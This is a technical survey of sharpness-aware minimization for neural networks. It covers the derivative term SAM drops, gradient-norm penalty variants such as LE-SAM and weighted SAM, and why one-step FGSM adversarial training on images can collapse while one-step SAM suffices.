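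Differentiating the one-step loss means differentiating $v$ too. Let $s=\nabla L(w+v)$ be the SAM gradient, and let

$$P=I-\frac{gg^\top}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}$$

be the matrix that removes from any vector its component along $g$. A small change $dw$ changes the gradient by $H\,dw$. Only the part of that change at right angles to $g$ affects $v$, because rescaling fixes the length, so $dv=\frac{\rho}{\lVert g\rVert_2}PH\,dw$. The chain rule then gives

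$$\nabla_w\big[L(w+v)\big]=s+\frac{\rho}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\,HPs .$$

SAM keeps $s$ and drops the rest. Foret and colleagues dropped it to save time. Computing the dropped term requires only Hessian-vector products, which standard software can compute without building the whole Hessian, but they make every update slower.

For a rough size, replace $s$ by its approximation $g+\rho Hg/\lVert g\rVert_2$. Since $Pg=0$, the large part disappears and the dropped term becomes

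$$\frac{\rho^2}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\;HPH\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

The last factor has length 1, so for a given curvature the term is proportional to $\rho^2/\lVert g\rVert_2$. The term is small while the gradient is large, and it grows as training approaches a minimum and the gradient shrinks.

SAM changes the ordinary gradient by about $\rho Hg/\lVert g\rVert_2$, and the dropped term can be as large as this change once $\lVert g\rVert_2$ falls to about $\rho$ times the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Foret and colleagues measured a largest eigenvalue of 1.0 after SAM training, so with $\rho=0.05$ this happens at a gradient norm of about 0.05.

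For the usual attacks on inputs, the derivative of the perturbation with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere. FGSM moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ times the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel, and a small change in the weights normally leaves every sign unchanged. The perturbation jumps only where a sign flips. PGD with sign steps behaves the same way if its starting point does not depend on the weights. Adversarial training with these attacks can therefore ignore the derivative without changing the gradient, although the perturbation may still not be the worst one. SAM would share this property if it used the $L_\infty$ ball, but with the usual $L_2$ ball the perturbation changes direction continuously as the weights change.

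### Far from a minimum and close to it

The toy loss $L(w)=\tfrac12(w_1^2+4w_2^2)$ is simple enough that we can also compute the exact worst perturbation. The table uses $\rho=0.1$, and its last row is the gradient that Danskin's theorem gives for the worst-case loss.

| | At $(1,\,1)$ | At $(0.01,\,0.01)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | $(1,\ 4)$ | $(0.01,\ 0.04)$ |
| SAM gradient | $(1.02425,\ 4.38806)$ | $(0.034,\ 0.428)$ |
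| Dropped term | $(-0.00166,\ 0.00166)$ | $(-0.166,\ 0.166)$ |
| SAM gradient plus dropped term | $(1.02259,\ 4.38972)$ | $(-0.132,\ 0.594)$ |
| Gradient of the worst-case loss | $(1.02269,\ 4.38957)$ | $(0.013,\ 0.440)$ |

At the second point, near the minimum, the gradient is a hundred times smaller than at $(1,1)$ and the dropped term is a hundred times larger. Including the term at $(1,1)$ brings the result about twelve times closer to the gradient of the worst-case loss, but the SAM gradient was already accurate to within 0.2% in each component. Near the minimum, including the term puts the result about nine times further from the gradient of the worst-case loss.

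The first component of the complete derivative even has the opposite sign, so gradient descent on the one-step loss would increase $w_1$ and move it away from the minimum. The one-step loss can fall because the surface around the weights becomes lower, or because the ascent step turns towards a direction in which the loss rises less. Increasing $w_1$ turns the step away from the $w_2$ direction, where the loss curves four times as strongly. If $w_1$ goes from 0.01 to 0.04 while $w_2$ stays at 0.01, the one-step loss drops from 0.0235 to 0.0192, but the worst-case loss rises from 0.0243 to 0.0252. The complete derivative therefore pushes the weights towards values at which a single ascent step misses the worst point. SAM avoids this by treating $v$ as a constant.

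### Training with the term put back

In an appendix, Foret and colleagues trained a small wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with and without the extra term. Throughout both runs, they measured the cosine similarity between the updates with and without the term, where 1 means that the updates point in the same direction. The similarity stayed very close to 1 for the first half of training and fell as the network neared convergence. This agrees with the dependence on $\rho^2/\lVert g\rVert_2$.

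The network trained without the term had the lower test error. Foret and colleagues had not expected this, called the reason "quite unclear" and asked for follow-up work. They describe the experiment, which used one network and one dataset, as initial, and they plot the errors without stating how large the difference is. The result shows that the version requiring less computation is good enough in this case, but it is weak evidence that the term does harm in general.

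The toy example suggests one explanation: late in training, the network with the term may lower its one-step loss by changing the direction of the ascent step instead of flattening the loss surface. One could test this by running many ascent steps on both trained networks and comparing their worst-case losses. A lower worst-case loss might still not be the cause of the better accuracy.

### Is a better approximation worse?

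Tiwary and Aananth argue more broadly that SAM generalizes well because of its approximations, and that more precise approximations make it generalize worse. They point out that the single step always ends exactly on the surface of the ball. They argue that a high loss there is typical of a sharp minimum, while an isolated spike inside the ball may be noise, which SAM never measures.

Tiwary and Aananth first replaced the single ascent step of length 0.05 with two, three or five shorter steps of the same total length, for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy was 97.3% with one, two or three steps and 97.4% with five, so the better approximations neither helped nor hurt. Tiwary and Aananth rely instead on sharpness, which was 0.0048 after training with one step and between 0.0081 and 0.0096 with more. But they measured sharpness as the rise in loss after one ascent step, which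 is the quantity that one-step training is designed to keep small. The reported spreads of about 0.003 are also large compared with the differences.

In the second experiment the perturbation had the same length but a random direction, so it also ended on the surface.

| Test accuracy | Ordinary training (SGD) | Random direction | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 96.9% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 82.3% | 83.5% |

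Tiwary and Aananth describe the random version as comparable to SAM, but it achieves about half of SAM's improvement in their own figures. The other half would come from the direction of the gradient. However, they copied the SGD and SAM figures from Foret and colleagues instead of rerunning the experiments, so a difference in set-up could account for part of the gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained all their versions themselves and found no substantial benefit from random perturbations.

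The argument about the surface also depends on the loss having spikes inside the ball, which Tiwary and Aananth do not show. Wherever the loss is bowl-shaped, the exact worst point in the ball is on the surface, as is the point that the single step reaches. Neither experiment tests the effect of the dropped derivative, since both change the perturbation $v$ and then treat it as a constant, as SAM does.

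### Steering away from the worst point

Because SAM ignores how $v$ changes with $w$, it computes a gradient at one point and applies it at another. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, ask why this should work better than using the gradient at $w$. They argue that the SAM gradient points more nearly from $w$ towards the highest loss in the neighbourhood, so a step in the opposite direction moves away from that point more directly.

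They saw this in plots of the loss surface during training, including one from epoch 150 of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and proved a version of it for a quadratic loss with positive curvature in every direction. If the SAM gradient is not parallel to $g$, then beyond some distance the loss is higher along the SAM gradient than along $g$. The distance condition is needed because the loss rises fastest along $g$ very close to $w$. The proof does not guarantee that this distance is as small as the radius used in training.

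For a quadratic loss the mechanism is easy to see, since

$$s=\Big(I+\frac{\rho}{\lVert g\rVert_2}H\Big)g .$$

The matrix stretches each component of the gradient according to the curvature in that direction. At $(0.01,0.01)$ in the toy example, it multiplies the first component by 3.4 and the second by 10.7. The ordinary gradient is 14 degrees from the axis of the second weight, the SAM gradient is 4.6 degrees from it, and the direction to the true worst point is 1.7 degrees from it. Including the dropped term gives a gradient 12.5 degrees from the axis on the other side.

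This explanation is consistent with Danskin's theorem. Chen and Zhou warn that applying the gradient from an estimated maximum may not reduce the worst-case loss, because a gradient from a distant point may contain little information about the surface near $w$. Their warning is correct for an estimate, but the theorem holds at any radius when the maximum is exact and unique, and on an $L_2$ ball the exact gradient points directly toward the worst point. The SAM gradient can therefore be a good substitute for the exact one even when $v$ is inexact, provided that $s$ points in nearly the right direction.

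Chen and Zhou then tried to improve the direction. Their method, XSAM, considers the plane that contains the ascent step and the SAM gradient, measures the loss at a fixed distance from $w$ in 20 to 40 directions within it, and moves the weights away from the direction with the highest loss. It searches only once per epoch, so it adds little computation. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, SGD reached 78.6% accuracy, SAM 80.9% and XSAM 81.2%. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, SAM reached 77.0% and XSAM 77.2%. XSAM's gains over SAM are consistent across the networks and datasets in these comparisons, which is evidence against the claim that any closer approximation makes SAM worse. However, these gains are much smaller than SAM's gain over SGD.

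One of Chen and Zhou's comparisons fits the explanation less well. In it, one method takes several ascent steps and then moves the weights more or less directly away from the point it reaches. With four steps, this method scored 80.4% on CIFAR-100, slightly below the 80.7% of SAM with four steps, although its direction of escape should have been better. They conclude that finding a good direction requires an explicit search.

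## The first-order form: a penalty on the gradient norm

When the radius is small, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on the steepness of the loss. This form suggests other ways to compute the SAM update and explains some of SAM's behaviour. However, the penalty does not capture curvature at a minimum, where the slope is zero however strongly the loss curves.

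### From the worst case to a penalty

The largest first-order rise within an $L_2$ ball of radius $\rho$ is $\rho\lVert g\rVert_2$, so the worst-case loss is

$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert_2\le\rho}L(w+v)=L(w)+\rho\lVert g\rVert_2+O(\rho^2).$$

Minimizing the first two terms by gradient descent requires the gradient of $\lVert g\rVert_2$. A small change $dw$ changes $g$ by $H\,dw$, and only the part of that change along $g$ affects its length. The gradient of the length is therefore $Hg/\lVert g\rVert_2$, and

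$$\nabla\big(L+\rho\lVert g\rVert_2\big)=g+\rho\,\frac{Hg}{\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

The SAM gradient equals the expression above to first order in $\rho$. Expanding the gradient around $w$ gives $\nabla L(w+v)\approx g+Hv$, and substituting $v=\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ gives $g+\rho\,Hg/\lVert g\rVert_2$. The term that SAM drops by not differentiating $v$ is of order $\rho^2$, so it does not appear here.

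For the toy loss $L(w)=\tfrac12(w_1^2+4w_2^2)$ at $(3,1)$, the loss is 6.5 and the gradient is $(3,4)$. With $\rho=0.05$, the penalty is 0.25, so the penalized loss is 6.750, while the loss at SAM's perturbed point is 6.754. The penalty adds $(0.03,0.16)$ to the gradient, for a total of $(3.03,4.16)$. This equals the SAM gradient exactly because the Hessian of this loss is constant.

For a ball in another norm, the penalty is $\rho\lVert g\rVert_*$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the dual norm. An $L_\infty$ ball, for example, gives a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. To first order, adversarial training on inputs likewise adds $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of each example's input gradient to its ordinary loss.

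### Mixing two gradients

Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, started from the penalty instead of the worst case. They minimize $L+\lambda\lVert g\rVert_2$, on the grounds that a small slope limits how much the loss can change nearby. The gradient of the penalty contains $H$ only in a product with one vector, which a finite difference approximates from two gradients a distance $r$ apart:

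$$H\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\approx\frac1r\Big[\nabla L\Big(w+r\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\Big)-g\Big].$$

Substituting this into the gradient of the penalized loss gives a weighted mixture:

$$\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{r}\Big)\,g+\frac{\lambda}{r}\,\nabla L\Big(w+r\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\Big).$$

Setting $\lambda=r$ removes the first term and gives SAM with $\rho=r$, and setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary training. The coefficient $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty and $r$ controls the accuracy of the approximation, but SAM uses $\rho$ for both. The approximation is inaccurate if $r$ is too large, because the Hessian changes along the step, or too small, because the two gradients are almost equal and their difference loses precision.

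Zhao and colleagues tuned the methods in sequence. They chose the learning rate for ordinary training, then $r$ for SAM from five values between 0.01 and 0.2, and finally the ratio $\lambda/r$ from nine values between 0.1 and 0.9. Ratios of 0.7 or 0.8 usually worked best. The table gives some of their test errors, in percent:

| | Ordinary training | SAM | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
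| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 19.0 | 16.5 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 15.9 | 15.3 | 14.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 23.2 | 22.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 20.5 |

The mixture is better than SAM in every row, usually by less than SAM's gain over ordinary training. Some of the advantage may come from the extra tuning. With $r=0.05$ and a ratio of 0.8, the penalty strength is 0.04. SAM with $\rho=0.04$ would have the same penalty to first order, but the search for SAM's radius included no value between 0.02 and 0.05.

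The mixture also made training more stable in one case. On CIFAR-10, with random squares of each image masked out, a VGG16 network without batch normalization failed to train with SAM at the learning rate that suited ordinary training. With a lower learning rate, SAM reached 6.2% error, worse than the 5.3% of ordinary training. With the mixture, the network trained at the original learning rate and reached 5.2% error.

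Ratios above 1 were harmful. At a ratio of 2, the gradient norm fell almost to zero right after training began, and the network stopped improving. The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, including on a plateau where the loss is high, so a strong enough penalty can trap the weights far from any good solution.

The mixture needs two gradients per update, as SAM does. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) reduces the computation by penalizing the gradient norm of only a few layers, chosen during training, and using the ordinary gradient for the rest.

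### At the bottom of a minimum

At an exact minimum $g=0$, so the penalty is zero whatever the curvature. The true rise in loss comes from the second-order term of the expansion and is about

$$\tfrac12\,\rho^2\,\lambda_{\max}(H),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. Two minima with equal loss and largest eigenvalues of 24 and 1, the values that Foret and colleagues measured without and with SAM, would tie under the penalized loss. The worst-case loss at $\rho=0.05$ would favour the flat one by about 0.03.

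The second-order term exceeds the penalty when the gradient norm falls below half of $\rho$ times the curvature along the gradient. If the gradient points in the sharpest direction, this threshold is 0.6 for the eigenvalue of 24 and 0.025 for the eigenvalue of 1. The penalty is therefore a poor estimate of sharpness late in training, and it becomes inaccurate sooner at sharp minima.

The penalty approximates the gradient of the worst-case rise in loss much better than the rise itself. At $(0.01,0.01)$ on the toy loss, with $\rho=0.1$, the penalty is 0.004 while the true worst-case rise is 0.024. But at this point the gradient of the penalized loss equals the SAM gradient, which is fairly close to the gradient of the exact worst-case loss. The penalty's gradient, $\rho Hg/\lVert g\rVert_2$, does not shrink as $g$ does, because $g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ always has unit length.

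This lasting pull can keep the weights from settling at a minimum, even though the penalty is zero there. Suppose there is one weight, the loss is a parabola and the learning rate is 0.05. The weight ends up jumping back and forth across the minimum, between $\pm0.075$ if the curvature is 24 and between $\pm0.0013$ if it is 1. On a surface with many minima, the wider jumps make it easier to leave a sharp minimum. The penalty can thus influence which minimum training reaches while having the same value at all of them.

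### Why a larger step can work better

Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, compared ways of computing such a penalty. They penalize the squared norm, $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert g\rVert_2^2$, whose gradient is $\gamma Hg$. Double backpropagation, which differentiates through the gradient computation itself, gives $Hg$ exactly. The alternative is a finite difference with step size $\tau$, which equals an average of the Hessian along the step:

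$$\frac{\nabla L(w+\tau g)-g}{\tau}=\frac1\tau\int_0^\tau H(w+tg)\,g\,dt .$$

The finite-difference method takes less compute than double backpropagation. For each layer of a fully connected network, an ordinary gradient takes about three matrix multiplications, the finite-difference method six, and double backpropagation nine. In residual networks, the finite-difference method ran more than twice as fast as double backpropagation.

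Karakida and colleagues trained a four-layer network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of $\gamma$ and $\tau$. Test accuracy was highest with fairly large steps, with $\tau$ around 0.1, and exceeded the accuracy obtained with the exact product. Steps in the downhill direction did worse, although they approximate the same quantity. The best settings were close to $\gamma=\tau$, where the method becomes SAM without the gradient rescaling.

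In a model with a constant Hessian, all of these versions give the same gradient, so the difference comes from how the Hessian changes along the step. Karakida and colleagues analysed this difference in a diagonal linear network, a model that is linear in its inputs but builds each coefficient from squared weights. Many settings of the coefficients fit the training data perfectly. Starting from small weights leads to a sparse solution, in which most coefficients are near zero, while larger starting weights spread the coefficients out. They proved that the penalty acts like starting from smaller weights, and that a modest uphill step strengthens this effect.

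They then trained the model on 50 examples with 100 inputs, only a few of which mattered. Larger uphill steps gave sparser solutions and lower test loss, until the step became so large that training diverged. The gradient norm at the end of training could not be used to tell these solutions apart, because it goes to zero for every solution that fits the data.

### Activation functions and the missing part of the Hessian

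An explicit penalty can fail where SAM succeeds, depending on the network's activation function. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a penalty of $\rho\lVert g\rVert_2$, computing the Hessian product explicitly. They trained one version with the ReLU and another with the GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. Without the penalty, both networks reached 76.8% accuracy. Raising $\rho$ up to 0.1 improved the GELU network but made the ReLU network worse, while SAM worked with both.

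They explain the difference by splitting the Hessian into two parts. Let $z$ be the network's outputs before they become probabilities, $J$ their derivative with respect to the weights, and $H_z$ the second derivative of the loss with respect to $z$. For one example,

$$H=J^\top H_zJ+\sum_k\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z_k}\,\nabla_w^2z_k .$$

The first part, the Gauss-Newton matrix, treats the network as linear in its weights. The second part accounts for the network's nonlinearity in its weights. Researchers often drop the second part because it vanishes once the network fits the data perfectly, but it is not negligible during training. Most of it depends on the second derivative of the activation function.

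The second derivative of a ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink, where software also sets it to zero. Suppose that the loss has a slope of 1 up to a kink at $w=0.02$ and a slope of 3 beyond it. At $w=0$ the second derivative is zero, so an explicit penalty changes nothing. A SAM step of 0.05 crosses the kink, so SAM uses the slope of 3. A real network has thousands of such kinks, where units switch on or off, and SAM's gradient can reflect the ones that its finite step crosses.

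Dauphin and colleagues tested the explanation by altering the second derivatives directly. They kept the ReLU and its first derivative but had the software return a smooth bump around zero as the second derivative. The penalty then worked nearly as well as with the GELU. When they set the GELU's second derivative to zero, the penalty performed as poorly as with the unmodified ReLU. The networks still computed the same functions, so this is strong evidence that the second derivative was responsible, though it comes from one architecture and one dataset. The result may also explain part of what Karakida and colleagues found, since residual networks normally use ReLUs.

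Adding Gaussian noise to the weights raises the average loss by about half the noise variance times the trace of $H$, the sum of its eigenvalues, so training with noise penalizes both parts of the Hessian. When Dauphin and colleagues penalized only the trace of the Gauss-Newton part, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.6 points, while noise and a penalty on the full trace helped little. They suggest that the other part of the Hessian is useful in the updates, and that shrinking it with a penalty removes this benefit.

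### Fixing the loss instead of the radius

*Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) argues that SAM penalizes the wrong quantity for most of training. It points out that, with a fixed radius, the term $\rho\lVert g\rVert_2$ is much larger than the curvature term $\tfrac12v^\top Hv$ until the gradient becomes small, and that the gradient norm varies a lot between batches. Since flatness depends on curvature, the paper argues that SAM pursues flatness effectively only near the end of training.

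The paper's alternative, Loss-Equated SAM (LE-SAM), fixes a budget $\sigma$ for the first-order rise in loss and adjusts the radius to match:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\sigma}{\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

With $\sigma=0.35$, the setting for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR, a gradient norm of 7 gives a radius of 0.05 and a gradient norm of 1 gives 0.35. Because the radius grows without limit as the gradient vanishes, some runs cap it and reduce $\sigma$ to zero towards the end of training. The cap for this network is 0.4. Each update computes two gradients, as in SAM, and an epoch took at most 3% longer than with SAM.

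According to the paper, the first-order term is now the constant $\sigma$, which has no gradient, so only the curvature term drives the update. The argument has a gap. The term $g^\top v$ stays constant only if $v$ changes with $w$, but LE-SAM holds $v$ fixed when it computes the gradient, as SAM does. With $v$ fixed, the gradient of $g^\top v$ is $Hv$, and the update follows

$$g+Hv=g+\sigma\frac{Hg}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}=\nabla\big(L+\sigma\log\lVert g\rVert_2\big).$$

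To first order, LE-SAM penalizes the logarithm of the gradient norm rather than the norm itself. Halving the norm lowers the penalty by the same amount whether the norm is large or small, so the penalty's effect on the update grows stronger as the gradient shrinks. SAM's penalty already brings curvature into the update through $Hg/\lVert g\rVert_2$, even when the gradient is large. LE-SAM changes the strength of this effect over the course of training.

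The experiments are more convincing than the derivation. The table gives test accuracies in percent, with the best of four other SAM variants in the fourth column:

| | Ordinary training | SAM | Best other variant | LE-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.3 | 80.2 | 80.7 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 81.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 | 84.9 |
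| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 81.9 | 84.5 | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 77.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 79.3 |

LE-SAM's gains over SAM on CIFAR-100 are well outside the spread between random seeds, but with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 there is almost no improvement. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace were also smaller after training with LE-SAM than with SAM.

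Another test used ordinary training for the first 160 of 200 epochs, then the sharpness-aware method for the last 40. Starting late reduced accuracy only slightly for SAM but substantially for LE-SAM. This fits the claim that LE-SAM has an effect throughout training. But LE-SAM's radii can be several times SAM's usual 0.05, so the larger radii could explain the result instead of the link between radius and gradient. Running SAM with the same schedule of radii, fixed in advance, would help distinguish these explanations.

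### Weighting the sharpness

A simpler way to change the balance is to multiply the sharpness by a weight. Yue, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Revisited*, minimize

$$L(w)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big[\max_{\lVert v\rVert_2\le\rho}L(w+v)-L(w)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ now lies between 0 and 1. A value of $\tfrac12$ gives SAM, and larger values favour flat regions over low ones. With plain gradient descent, the update is the mixture of Zhao and colleagues with a ratio of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so their preferred ratio of 0.8 corresponds to $\gamma=0.44$. With momentum or Adam the methods differ, because Yue and colleagues keep the sharpness term out of the optimizer's running averages, so that it reflects only the current step. This improved accuracy in most of their tests.

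They illustrate the weight on a two-parameter surface that has a sharp minimum with a loss of 0.28 and a flat one with a loss of 0.36. From the same starting point, SAM and the weighted version with $\gamma=0.6$ both reached the sharp minimum, while the weighted version with $\gamma=0.95$ reached the flat one. A $\gamma$ of 0.95 corresponds to a ratio of 19, far above the ratio of 2 at which Zhao and colleagues' network stopped learning, so we can infer little from the example about which weight suits a real network.

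The LE-SAM paper also tried a weighted version, with weights of 1.5 to 1.6 on the sharpness, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by a further 0.2 to 0.5 points. This need not contradict the finding that weights below 1 work best, because to first order only the product of the weight and the radius (or the loss budget) matters, and the weighted version used different budgets. For the ResNet-18, which gained the most, the weight rose from 1 to 1.5 but the budget fell from 0.35 to 0.15, so the overall penalty became weaker.

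## Why one ascent step can fail for inputs and suffice for weights

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) both estimate a worst case from a single gradient step. For inputs, this estimate can fail partway through training, and the network then loses all its robustness. For weights, one step finds only a small part of the sharpness late in training, yet networks trained with five-step SAM classify new images about as well as those trained with one-step SAM.

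### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with seven-step projected gradient descent (PGD) requires eight gradients per update, seven to find the perturbation and one to change the weights. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to FGSM, which requires two. They identified a failure they call catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images.

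They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255 and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starting points. The table gives accuracies in percent:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the unmodified image | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1 | 38.9 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.0 | 42.4 |
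| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.5 | 50.7 |

The method starts from a random point anywhere in the ball and clips the result if the step leaves it. To stop a run in time, Wong and colleagues measured PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images. They conclude that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD. That holds against the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD training, but Wong and colleagues' own PGD run did better, although it took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM.

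Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such collapse on test images. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. The network had overfitted to FGSM, the attack used in training, rather than to the training images.

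### When the loss stops being linear

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the input gradient is the same throughout the ball. Suppose instead that an image has one pixel and that its loss is $1+\sin(3\pi u/2)$, where $u=\delta/\epsilon$ lies between $-1$ and 1. The slope at $u=0$ is positive, so FGSM moves to $u=1$, where the loss is 0. Training on this example corrects nothing, although a perturbation a third as large, at $u=\tfrac13$, raises the loss from 1 to 2.

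Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the input gradient at an image and at a random point $x+r$ in its ball. In the collapsing network, this alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, leaving gradients inside the same ball almost perpendicular. The FGSM and PGD perturbations also stopped pointing in similar directions.

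The same collapse happened in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, which is small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies pixel noise. On a clean image its output was mostly negative, so the ReLUs behind it were off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on and changed the gradient completely. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

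Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks. But they proved that a wide one-layer network with random initial weights has an alignment of at least 0.5, and they measured 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18. These results help explain why FGSM works early in training, but not why training later reaches weights at which the loss is so far from linear. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) still judged that existing methods did not adequately explain the mechanism.

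### Shorter steps and aligned gradients

Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps because it produces examples throughout the ball, whereas plain FGSM produces only corners, where every pixel has changed by the full $\epsilon$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD and then moving each perturbation to a corner. Training on these corners gave 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD. So corners are adequate training examples, provided the attack finds the right ones.

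Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. For an image with $d$ colour values and an FGSM step of size $\alpha$, the root-mean-square length of the perturbation is

$$\sqrt d\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}} .$$

With a random start and $\alpha=1.25\epsilon$, the step that Wong and colleagues recommend, the perturbation is 89% of the length of a plain FGSM perturbation. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the length, so even a modest reduction helps. At a radius of 8/255, plain FGSM reached 36.4% robust accuracy with the full 8/255 step and 45.4% with a step of 7/255, about the same as the 45.6% with a random start. All three runs used early stopping.

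*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another account, in which a random start helps the network recover after a collapse. In its test, FGSM training without a random start switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust, while training with a random start and no PGD failed after about 15,000 batches. The two accounts are compatible, since randomness is not essential in either. A random start may also only delay the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it did so from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

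A random start also fails at larger radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it extended the range in which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, and that robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. They therefore added a penalty called GradAlign to the training loss, which is proportional to

$$1-\cos\!\big(\nabla_x\ell(w;x,y),\ \nabla_x\ell(w;x+r,y)\big)$$

averaged over images and random points. This prevented the collapse at every radius they tried, up to 32/255, and in training runs of up to 200 epochs. Differentiating the penalty requires double backpropagation, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) simplified GradAlign until only random noise on the images remained. The noise alone prevented the collapse, and the paper attributes this to better local linearity.

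GradAlign's success is good evidence that nonlinearity matters, because its penalty acts directly on gradient direction. But the radius does not have the same effect on every dataset. On ImageNet, plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs but plain FGSM did not, the opposite of what happened on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds.

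### More ascent steps on the weights

In an appendix, Foret and colleagues trained a wide residual network with one, two, three and five steps of projected gradient ascent on the weights. The table gives averages over 20 runs:

| Ascent steps | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 sharpness | CIFAR-100 test error | CIFAR-100 sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77% | 0.17 | 16.72% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2.76% | 0.82 | 16.59% | 1.83 |
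| 3 | 2.73% | 1.49 | 16.62% | 2.36 |
| 5 | 2.77% | 2.26 | 16.60% | 2.82 |

Sharpness here is the rise in training error rate on a batch, apparently in percentage points, rather than the rise in loss. The column does not show whether more steps produce sharper networks, because more steps also find more of the sharpness that is already there. Foret and colleagues report that for most of training, one step found nearly as bad a perturbation as several did. A difference appeared near convergence, when five steps raised the error rate on a CIFAR-10 batch by about three points more than one step did.

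On CIFAR-10, finding a perturbation that raised the loss much more made no difference to test error. On CIFAR-100, taking several ascent steps lowered the error by about 0.1 points, which Foret and colleagues consider statistically significant. Five steps require six gradients per update instead of two, tripling the computation for this small gain.

### Possible reasons for the difference

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, while SAM normally rescales the gradient. This difference may contribute to FGSM's failure, because a sign step goes to a corner of the $L_\infty$ ball, as far from the centre as possible, where the linear approximation has the most room for error. But a sign step alone is not enough to ruin training, since Foret and colleagues also tried sign steps on the weights and still got better accuracy than with random perturbations. They compared only test accuracy, so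 they may not have noticed if the sign steps missed the worst perturbation.

There is more evidence that the radius matters. On CIFAR-10, all the methods that Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared performed about equally well up to a radius of 6/255. At larger radii, even two-step PGD eventually collapsed. Whether one step suffices depends on how much the gradient changes across the ball, and that depends on both the radius and the curvature. At SAM's usual radius of 0.05, if the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 1.0, as Foret and colleagues measured after SAM training, the weight gradient changes by at most about 0.05 along the step. One step is accurate while the gradient is much larger than that, as it is for most of training.

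Near a minimum, the gradient is small and the ascent step can point in a poor direction, but even the worst perturbation raises the loss only slightly, by about 0.001 with the same radius and eigenvalue. In the collapsed image network, by contrast, the perturbations that FGSM missed caused an error on every test image.

One-step SAM also succeeds partly because developers tune $\rho$ and would normally reject a radius at which the single step made training fail. A defender against adversarial inputs cannot reduce $\epsilon$ simply because one step works badly at that radius.

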